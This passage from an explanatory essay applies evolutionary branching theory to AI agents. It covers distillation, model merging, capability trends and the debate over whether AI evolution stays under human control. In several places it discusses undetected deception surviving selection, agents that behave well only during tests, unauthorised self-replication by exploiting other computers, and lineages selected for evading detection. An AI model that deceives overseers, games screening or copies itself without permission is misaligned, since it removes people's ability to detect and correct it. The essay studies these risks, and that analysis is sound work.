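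Richer training signals can carry traits further. Tang and colleagues also tried distillation in which the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next word. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Such a trait is only partly hidden, because those probabilities include the ones for animal names. When they removed the names from the comparison in a similar test, almost nothing passed from one Pythia model to a larger one. They also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary prose, even after filtering.

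Most of these tests concern favourite animals, so they are weak evidence about goals that affect behaviour in many situations. But they suggest that two groups of agents with a recent common ancestor could become more alike through training data unrelated to their goals.

### M2N2: merging with shared rewards

M2N2 (Model Merging of Natural Niches), a system from Abrantes and colleagues, combines competition that preserves variety with merging that removes it. It splits the reward for each test item using the same rule that the proposed sales market uses for fees.

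Suppose a population contains ten models. Nine solve only item A and one solves only item B. Each item is worth 1, split equally among the models that solve it, so each A-solver earns 1/9 and the B-solver earns 1. Without splitting, all ten would earn the same, and the only B-solver could easily disappear by chance.

M2N2 creates each new model in four steps:

1. It picks a first parent, favouring models with a high shared reward.
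2. It picks a second parent that does well where the first does badly.
3. It cuts both parents' lists of weights at the same random point. It mixes them in one proportion before the cut and in the reverse proportion after it, so the child can take most of its early layers from one parent and most of its later layers from the other.
4. It adds the child to the population if the child does better than the worst member, which it then removes.

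In the second step, M2N2 scores a possible partner by adding up its advantage over the first parent on each item, giving more weight to items that few models solve. If the first parent is an A-solver, the B-solver scores 1 and every other A-solver scores 0. If the first parent is the B-solver, each A-solver scores 1/9. M2N2 therefore pairs models that differ, which is the opposite of the preference that helps birds to split.

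A child that solved both items would score 1/10 for A, which ten models would now solve, and 1/2 for B. Its total of 0.60 would exceed the B-solver's 0.50 and each A-solver's 0.10. Sharing keeps the rare specialist in the population long enough for merging to produce a generalist, which can then replace both kinds of specialist.

The experiments showed a similar pattern. When Abrantes and colleagues evolved digit classifiers from random weights, the variety of solved items rose sharply at first and then declined as weaker models disappeared, but the population as a whole could still solve most of the training examples.

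They also merged two language models based on Llama 2, one specialised in maths and the other in tasks such as shopping on a website. The scores below are out of 100, and the merging methods' scores are averages of three runs.

| Model | Maths | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths specialist | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Web specialist | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |
| M2N2 without the pairing rule | 40.3 | 85.8 | 63.0 |
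| M2N2 without the random cut | 34.3 | 88.0 | 61.2 |
| Ordinary genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |

M2N2 had the best average, but the pairing rule added only 0.5 points, less than the variation between runs. The merged model also lost almost half the maths specialist's score. It would be a good replacement for both parents if every user needed both skills, but users who wanted only maths would have a reason to keep the specialist.

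Merging worked better for image generators. Abrantes and colleagues combined one model that specialised in Japanese prompts with three that worked mainly in English, and selected merged models using only Japanese captions. The final model scored slightly higher than the Japanese specialist at matching images to captions, and produced more consistent images than any parent when given the same caption in both languages.

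Abrantes and colleagues expect models that evolve together under such a system to remain compatible, because a model that could no longer merge would leave no useful offspring. They also suggest that pairing models partly by compatibility could produce separate "species" that merge only among themselves. They did not test either idea.

### Which exchanges would blur a split

Merging would blur a split most if developers did it often and the merged models worked. Averaging has an even stronger effect than sexual reproduction. If every agent were replaced each week by the average of two randomly chosen parents, then without selection or mutation the variance of the agents' goals would halve every week. After five weeks, the standard deviation would be less than a fifth of its original value. Two medium-billed birds can still have a few chicks with extreme bills, because the genes for extreme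 bills survive, but averaging two models can't recover an extreme that earlier averaging has removed.

Occasional merges would do much less harm. In the sales market with limits at ±0.5, agents in the middle earned about 16 percent less than the two groups. If they also left 16 percent fewer copies, and working merges of the two groups replaced 2 percent of all agents each week, agents in the middle would make up at most 0.02/0.16, or one eighth, of the population, by the same arithmetic as for newcomers to an island. Their share would probably be smaller, because they would compete most with each other as they multiplied.

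| Exchange | Likely effect on a split between two goals |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning from one parent | Leaves it intact unless training pushes both groups the same way |
| Frequent merging of compatible models | Blurs it quickly |
| Merging that fails because the parents conflict | Leaves it intact if developers discard the failures |
| Routing between specialists | Leaves it intact |
| Distilling the other group's behaviour on the job | Blurs it, even across architectures |
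| Distilling an unrelated skill from the other group | Mostly leaves it intact if the base models differ, but may pass on hidden traits if they are the same |

These effects are inferred from experiments on skills, labels and simple preferences. The first row shows that inheritance from one parent does not guarantee a lasting split. In the Hugging Face trees, many child models changed in the same direction, and two groups of agents could converge in the same way without exchanging anything.

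Open models seem most like bacteria overall, since most have one parent, a minority are merges, and useful traits can pass between distant families through text. A split would be most fragile soon after it began, when the two groups still shared a base model and had not learned many conflicting responses. A split among the imaginary firm's agents would be even more fragile, because they all run on the same weights and differ only in their instructions. A manager could blur the groups by pasting a few sentences from one agent's prompt into another's.

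## Selection by developers in a changing market

In the bird model, the food supply never changes and nobody chooses which birds breed. Neither assumption holds for AI, because developers release better models every few months and decide which ones to copy, sell or withdraw.

### Splitting while another trait improves

The firm's sales agents would probably keep getting more capable while their goals evolved. *Evolutionary branching under slow directional evolution* (Ito and Dieckmann, 2013) showed that steady improvement in one trait can prevent a split in another, even if the two traits are unrelated.

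In the proposed sales market, where agents share each customer's fee, an improvement in one agent can undo a split that has just begun. Customers' preferences have a standard deviation of 1, and each agent has a reach of 0.5. Suppose two groups have just begun to separate, with goals at −0.05 and +0.05. If either group becomes rare, its agents earn about 8 percent more than the others, which protects it. But if one agent at −0.05 acquires an improvement that lets it serve every customer 10 percent better, its descendants replace both groups, and the split has to start again. By the time the groups have reached −0.2 and +0.2, agents in a rare group earn about 3.6 times as much as the others, so a 10 percent improvement in one group can no longer eliminate the other.

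Ito and Dieckmann derived how strong disruptive selection must be for a split to survive this early stage:

σ · D / |G| > √2

D is the curvature of invasion fitness along the goal scale, which measures disruptive selection. G is the slope of invasion fitness along the capability scale, which measures selection for improvement. σ is the typical size of an inherited change, with the two traits scaled so that their typical changes are equally large. The population must also evolve towards the middle goal first, as it does in the sales market.

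A typical change in goal, starting from the middle, raises growth by ½Dσ², and a typical change in capability raises it by |G|σ. The condition therefore says that the gain from the goal change must be at least 71 percent of the gain from the capability change. In the sales market, with copies in proportion to earnings, it gives these results:

| Typical inherited changes | Gain from goal change | Gain from capability change | Ratio | Condition met? |
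|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal moves 0.1; small improvement in capability | 6% | 5% | 1.2 | yes |
| Goal moves 0.1; large improvement in capability | 6% | 20% | 0.3 | no |
| Both changes half as large as in the first row | 1.5% | 2.5% | 0.6 | no |

The last row fails because halving a change in goal quarters its benefit, while halving a change in capability only halves the benefit. Ito and Dieckmann (2012) note in *Evolutionary-branching lines and areas in bivariate trait spaces* that if inherited changes were infinitely small, a population could split only where there was no directional selection.

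In simulations, more than 97 percent of the populations that met the condition split before they had improved by more than the theory allowed. In populations of about 600, close to the size of the imaginary firm's, the share was above 95 percent even though mutations were frequent. Some populations that did not meet the condition also split, but only after improving for much longer.

A population with many traits may never stop evolving. *Individual-Based models for adaptive diversification in high-dimensional phenotype spaces* (2015) applies Ito and Dieckmann's result to populations whose traits keep cycling or changing chaotically. Strong enough competition can still split such a population at right angles to the direction in which it is evolving, but that direction keeps changing, so the population may meet the condition for splitting only temporarily. Two populations can also follow the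 same path and differ in whether they split, because the path depends only on the slope of invasion fitness, while splitting also depends on its curvature. A record of steadily improving AI models would therefore not show whether a split was likely.

All of this concerns improvements that arise in one lineage and spread by outcompeting the others. If the firm gave all its agents a better underlying model on the same day, both groups would benefit and neither would replace the other. Much of the improvement in AI agents arrives this way, so improvements may be less likely to disrupt a split among agents than the table suggests. A shared upgrade could still disrupt a split if the new model responded differently to the old instructions.

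### How fast AI conditions change

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks how long a task models can complete half the time, counting a task's length as the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year, on its mostly software-related tasks. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

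The research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, September 2026).

These figures suggest that selection strongly favours capability when separate lineages compete, since a lineage that falls 3.6 months behind can handle tasks only half as long. But we can't calculate G from them without knowing how many more copies a lineage gains from a given improvement, which no published study appears to have measured.

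Rapid change also affects the market itself, in ways that could help or hinder a split:

- **More capable agents may serve a wider range of customers.** If each agent's reach grew from 0.5 to more than 1, the middle of the sales market would stop being a branching point.
- **Cheaper agents may make small niches profitable.** A specialist that costs $3,000 a month to run can't survive on customers who pay $300. After a year at Epoch AI's rate, an equally capable one would cost about $230.

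A gradual change can also have a sudden effect. *The transition from evolutionary stability to branching* (Dercole, Della Rossa and Landi, 2016) analyses what happens when slowly changing conditions turn a stable trait value into a branching point. The population can then move to a distant state that already existed but was previously out of reach. If the standard deviation of customers' preferences gradually rose from 0.45 to 0.55, the sales agents would cross such a threshold at 0.5.

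Customers' preferences might also shift as a whole. Ito and Dieckmann point out that a moving branching point can prevent a population from getting close enough to split, or destroy two types that have just formed. Their 2012 paper gives an approximate formula for how close the population must be. In the sales market, with typical changes of 0.1, the agents' average goal would have to be within about 0.15 units of the customers' average preference. If the agents' goals had a standard deviation of 0.1, natural selection would close about 4 percent of any gap each week. The agents would therefore stay too far behind to split if the market moved by more than about 0.006 units a week, or 0.3 units a year.

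### Model generations and the time a split takes

Splits that begin with small differences usually take many generations. *Evolution of heritable behavioural differences in a model of social division* allowed a simulated population 100,000 or 150,000 generations to divide into specialists in two subtasks, even though the population started at the branching point. That figure was an estimate of the time most runs would need, not a measured average. The next table converts it and three earlier examples into calendar time, using generations of three months and one week. Three months is the short end of Lo and Zhao's range for one cycle of training and deployment, and one week is the imaginary firm's replacement cycle.

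| Split | Generations | At three months each | At one week each |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* S cells grown alone (2 of 12 cultures) | about 60 | 15 years | 14 months |
| *E. coli* on glucose and acetate | up to 1,000 | 250 years | 19 years |
| Model fish in the larger lake | 8,600 | 2,150 years | 165 years |
| Simulated division of labour | 100,000 | 25,000 years | 1,900 years |

Even the fastest case takes 14 months, during which METR's measure of task length would grow about 14-fold. A gradual split among successive releases of large models therefore seems very unlikely at the current pace of change. It is more plausible among agents that inherit prompts, which can pass through hundreds of generations while the underlying model stays the same.

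A major weakness of the comparison is that one model generation can bring much more change than one bacterial generation. The table is therefore a guide to how long branching might take, but it doesn't predict how soon different types of AI could appear.

### Training and deployment can reward different things

Even if customers never changed, a developer might train a model in different conditions from those in which people use it. Dalla Riva proves that a language model can treat two situations as identical and still predict its training text as well as possible, unless the situations lead to different text somewhere in the training data.

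Suppose the firm trains its agents on sales conversations that end at the moment of purchase. Those conversations may not show which customers will return and which feel cheated, so a model can treat both the same without lowering its training score. After release, the firm earns more from agents that can tell them apart. Two models with the same training score could then earn very different amounts, and selection would begin to act on a difference that had no effect during training.

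Dalla Riva's theorem assumes a fixed set of training contexts and a model whose weights no longer change. The experiments used small models and texts in several languages, so they tested the mathematics but not how large commercial models behave. Dalla Riva also argues that the world cannot stay fixed for long because models help change it. Their text enters later training data, and other programs come to depend on the code they write. The models resemble the *E. coli* that create a second food by releasing acetate. The carrying capacity K(x) of an AI type would then depend partly on the types that came before it.

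In the sales market, a developer therefore cannot determine the strength of disruptive selection from training scores alone. The developer would have to measure it in deployment and repeat the measurements as the market changed.

### When variants are no longer random

The branching model also assumes that mutations arise regardless of whether they are useful. But AI developers choose many changes deliberately, and AI agents increasingly propose and test changes to themselves. Lo and Zhao compare how quickly Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed evolution adapt to a new environment.

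In the model, each agent chooses one of two actions. In every generation, one action succeeds for the whole population, and agents that chose the other leave no copies. Suppose patient selling succeeds in 80 percent of generations and hard selling in the rest. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80 percent of its agents sell patiently. If all its agents always made the same choice, it would eventually die out. If they were divided equally between the two actions, it would grow about 18 percent less per generation than the best lineage.

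Darwinian evolution depends on the best lineage already existing. If that lineage begins as one agent in a thousand, and the rest of the population divides its choices equally, it needs about 36 generations on average to make up half the population, or about 72 if it begins as one in a million. The best behaviour does not have to exist at the start if agents can pass on what they learn (Lamarckian evolution) or can also test variants of themselves (agent-directed evolution).

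Lo and Zhao prove that if learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution is the fastest in the long run and Darwinian evolution is the slowest. More variants always speed up adaptation, though on hard problems the benefit levels off.

Speed helps only if the tests measure the right thing. If the agents evaluate their variants with a test that wrongly scores 60 percent patience as ideal, they converge on 60 percent and lose about 9 percent of growth every generation. Testing more variants only gets them there sooner. Natural selection on actual results can eventually correct the mistake, but perhaps slowly.

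This model can't produce a split, because one behaviour is best however many others adopt it. But it suggests how directed variation might affect a market in which crowding matters. If the sales agents tested variants on real customers, a lineage already to one side of the middle could keep whichever variant moved it furthest outwards. With typical changes of 0.1 units, the best of ten random variants would move it outwards by about 0.15 units on average, whereas a single random variant would be as likely to move it inwards as outwards. Wider searches would also find larger changes, and near the middle, large changes in goal bring disproportionate gains. The pull towards capability would then be less of an obstacle to a split.

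If the agents tested their variants against one fixed benchmark instead, every lineage would converge on the same goal. So directed variation could speed up a split or prevent it, depending on whether test scores reflect how many other agents already do the same thing.

A developer who expects the middle of a market to become crowded can skip the gradual stage of selection by building two products at once, one for each side of the market. The two types would then avoid the early stage, when chance or a single improvement can easily eliminate one of them. But because the developer designed the split, finding both types in the market would not be evidence of branching.

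### The dispute over evolvable AI

Researchers disagree about how much control developers will keep over this process. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition among AI companies already amounts to natural selection and will give AI systems drives towards self-preservation, dominance and accumulating resources.

*The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, replied that this does not follow, because people choose which AI systems to keep and can select for obedience. They compare the process to domestication. The more evolution is guided by intelligent planning, they argue, the less it resembles the blind selection that made wild animals selfish. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous.

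The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on the question in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. In the abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish two scenarios. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens. They argue that selfish replication then reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

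Boudry answered in the same journal in July 2026 with a condensed version of an earlier essay, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry replied. Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous and that developers should not release self-replicating agents. They disagree about whether human selection is a reliable safeguard and about how close the ecosystem scenario is.

#### Does breeding for intelligence weaken control?

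Farmers bred cattle for milk and sheep for wool, traits that did not help the animals escape. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, three researchers argue that AI is different because developers select for intelligence, which would help a system deceive people and evade their control.

Boudry objects in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. Chess programs, for example, have far surpassed people at chess without becoming harder to control. This shows that a system can become more capable without becoming more ambitious, but it is weak evidence about AI agents. A chess program only chooses moves on a board, so it has no opportunity to escape, while an agent may be able to write code, spend money and use other computers.

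The objection is stronger if it is about what selection rewards. Developers retrain or withdraw systems that they catch deceiving them, so detected deception makes a system less likely to be copied. The argument does not apply to deception that developers fail to detect.

#### Can breeders see what they are selecting?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that developers will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. If a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at the 95 percent confidence level, which would mean about 300 failures in a million uses.

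Boudry accepts this limitation but points out in *What Does AI Want?* that farmers also bred animals by their visible traits for thousands of years without understanding genetics. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a flaw in an AI model, unlike a flaw in one animal, can appear in a million identical copies overnight.

#### Are many breeders an ecosystem?

Anyone can copy and modify an open model, and different users select for different things. A company may want an obedient model, while a social platform wants one that holds people's attention and a criminal wants one that evades filters. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry wrote that this resembles ecology more than husbandry.

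Boudry replies that AI development resembles the breeding of dogs and crops, which thousands of people did independently and often unconsciously. A criminal who breeds a harmful AI system still counts as a breeder. Boudry adds that because human preferences vary, AI systems are less likely to all evolve towards one selfish type.

The distinction between breeders and ecosystems combines two questions that should be separated when predicting a split: who copies the agents and what determines their success. At the imaginary sales firm, people copy the agents, but customers determine which ones earn most. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which the dispute also covers, agents modify themselves and produce the next generation, but human-made coding tests largely determine which ones reproduce. The sales market can produce disruptive selection even when people control all the copying, because an agent's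 earnings fall as similar agents multiply, whereas a fixed coding test creates no such pressure.

#### How close is an ecosystem?

Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without being explicitly told to, and copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this behaviour did not evolve, but argue that it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. They also argue that the possible harm is severe enough to justify acting before the evidence is conclusive.

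Boudry considers it plausible that some AI systems will eventually reproduce in the wild, by accident or through deliberate release, but does not think current methods are close to it. Boudry also expects defenders to keep such systems in check, as they have with computer viruses. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a version of Boudry's first essay, nevertheless warns that selection would favour the systems best at surviving attempts to destroy them.

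For the ecosystem scenario to arise, AI systems would have to copy themselves, and the copies would also have to vary, pass on their differences and survive long enough for those differences to matter. The replication experiments give reason to doubt that people will always control copying, but they do not show that natural selection is already shaping AI systems outside that control. A history of domestication does not guarantee continued human control either. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of domesticated animals and plants that return to the wild, notes that many succeed even though domestication can make them less suited to life there.

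Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose judging each deployment by five properties instead of by a general label:

- whether agents can create new instances of themselves
- whether prompts, memories, tools or other features persist from one version to the next
- whether something produces variation, such as rewriting or merging
- whether rewards, users or markets select among the variants
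- whether the agents can reach outside systems, such as browsers or cloud computers

The imaginary firm's agents have inherited prompts, variation and selection, but they can't copy themselves. They could therefore split without any risk of reproducing beyond the firm's control. Rana and Singh also want developers to record the descent of prompts, memories and merged models, and a test for branching would require the same records.

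### What developers can do to a split

A developer who controls copying can keep a type that selection would remove. Suppose patient agents earn 10 percent less than pushy ones, however common they are, and the firm reserves 30 percent of its places for them. Both types persist, and the quota reduces total earnings by only 3 percent. This is not a stable polymorphism, because the patient type has no advantage when rare. If the firm abolished the quota and copied agents each week in proportion to their earnings, the patient share would fall from 30 percent to 1 percent in about 36 weeks.

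Developers can also remove a type that selection favours, but one removal may not be enough. If pushy agents served a neglected group of customers, new ones could arise from altered copies and spread again. If a rare pushy agent leaves 72 percent more copies than the others, as an agent at 0.3 does when the rest are in the middle of the sales market, weekly screening would have to delete at least 42 percent of pushy agents before copying to stop them from spreading.

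Screening could also change which pushy agents survive. If it caught 60 percent of one variant each week, that variant would shrink by about 31 percent a week. An equally profitable variant that behaved well during tests would still grow by 20 percent a week if screening caught only 30 percent of it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make the same point with antibiotics, which favour resistant bacteria unless they kill the whole population. The firm in the screening example controls all the copying, so the problem can arise even in a breeder scenario.

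Separating agents by purpose is probably the easiest way to create lasting differences. The firm could send all customers who prefer a quick deal to one group of agents and all who prefer a long relationship to another. The groups would no longer compete, and their goals would evolve towards the average preferences of their own customers, about −0.8 and +0.8. Those goals would stay different even if agents with intermediate goals were equally capable, because the firm would not assign those agents any customers. Each group could also split again, because preferences within each half of the market would have a standard deviation of about 0.6, still larger than an agent's reach of 0.5.

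Dog breeds persist because breeders decide which dogs may mate. Developers could similarly select AI models for coding, customer service and companionship separately, and these models could develop different goals without ever having competed with each other. Their differences would last only as long as developers kept the purposes separate. If one general model became cheaper and better at every task, a developer could replace all of them at once, even if each had been stable against small changes to the others.

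In an ecosystem scenario, nobody could impose quotas or assign customers, so types would last only under the ecological conditions that hold for bacteria. In Tierra, a simulation of self-copying programs that Boudry describes, these conditions arose without a designer choosing the types, when parasites evolved that exploited other programs. Such parasites do worse as their hosts become rare, which can protect both types from extinction. AI systems in the wild might similarly divide into those that gather their own computing power and those that steal it from others.

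Attempts to destroy the lineages would create strong directional selection for evading detection. If a typical change in evasiveness raised a lineage's growth by 20 percent and a typical change in goal raised it by only 6 percent, Ito and Dieckmann's condition would not be met. The lineages best at evading detection could then keep replacing the rest before groups with different goals had time to separate.
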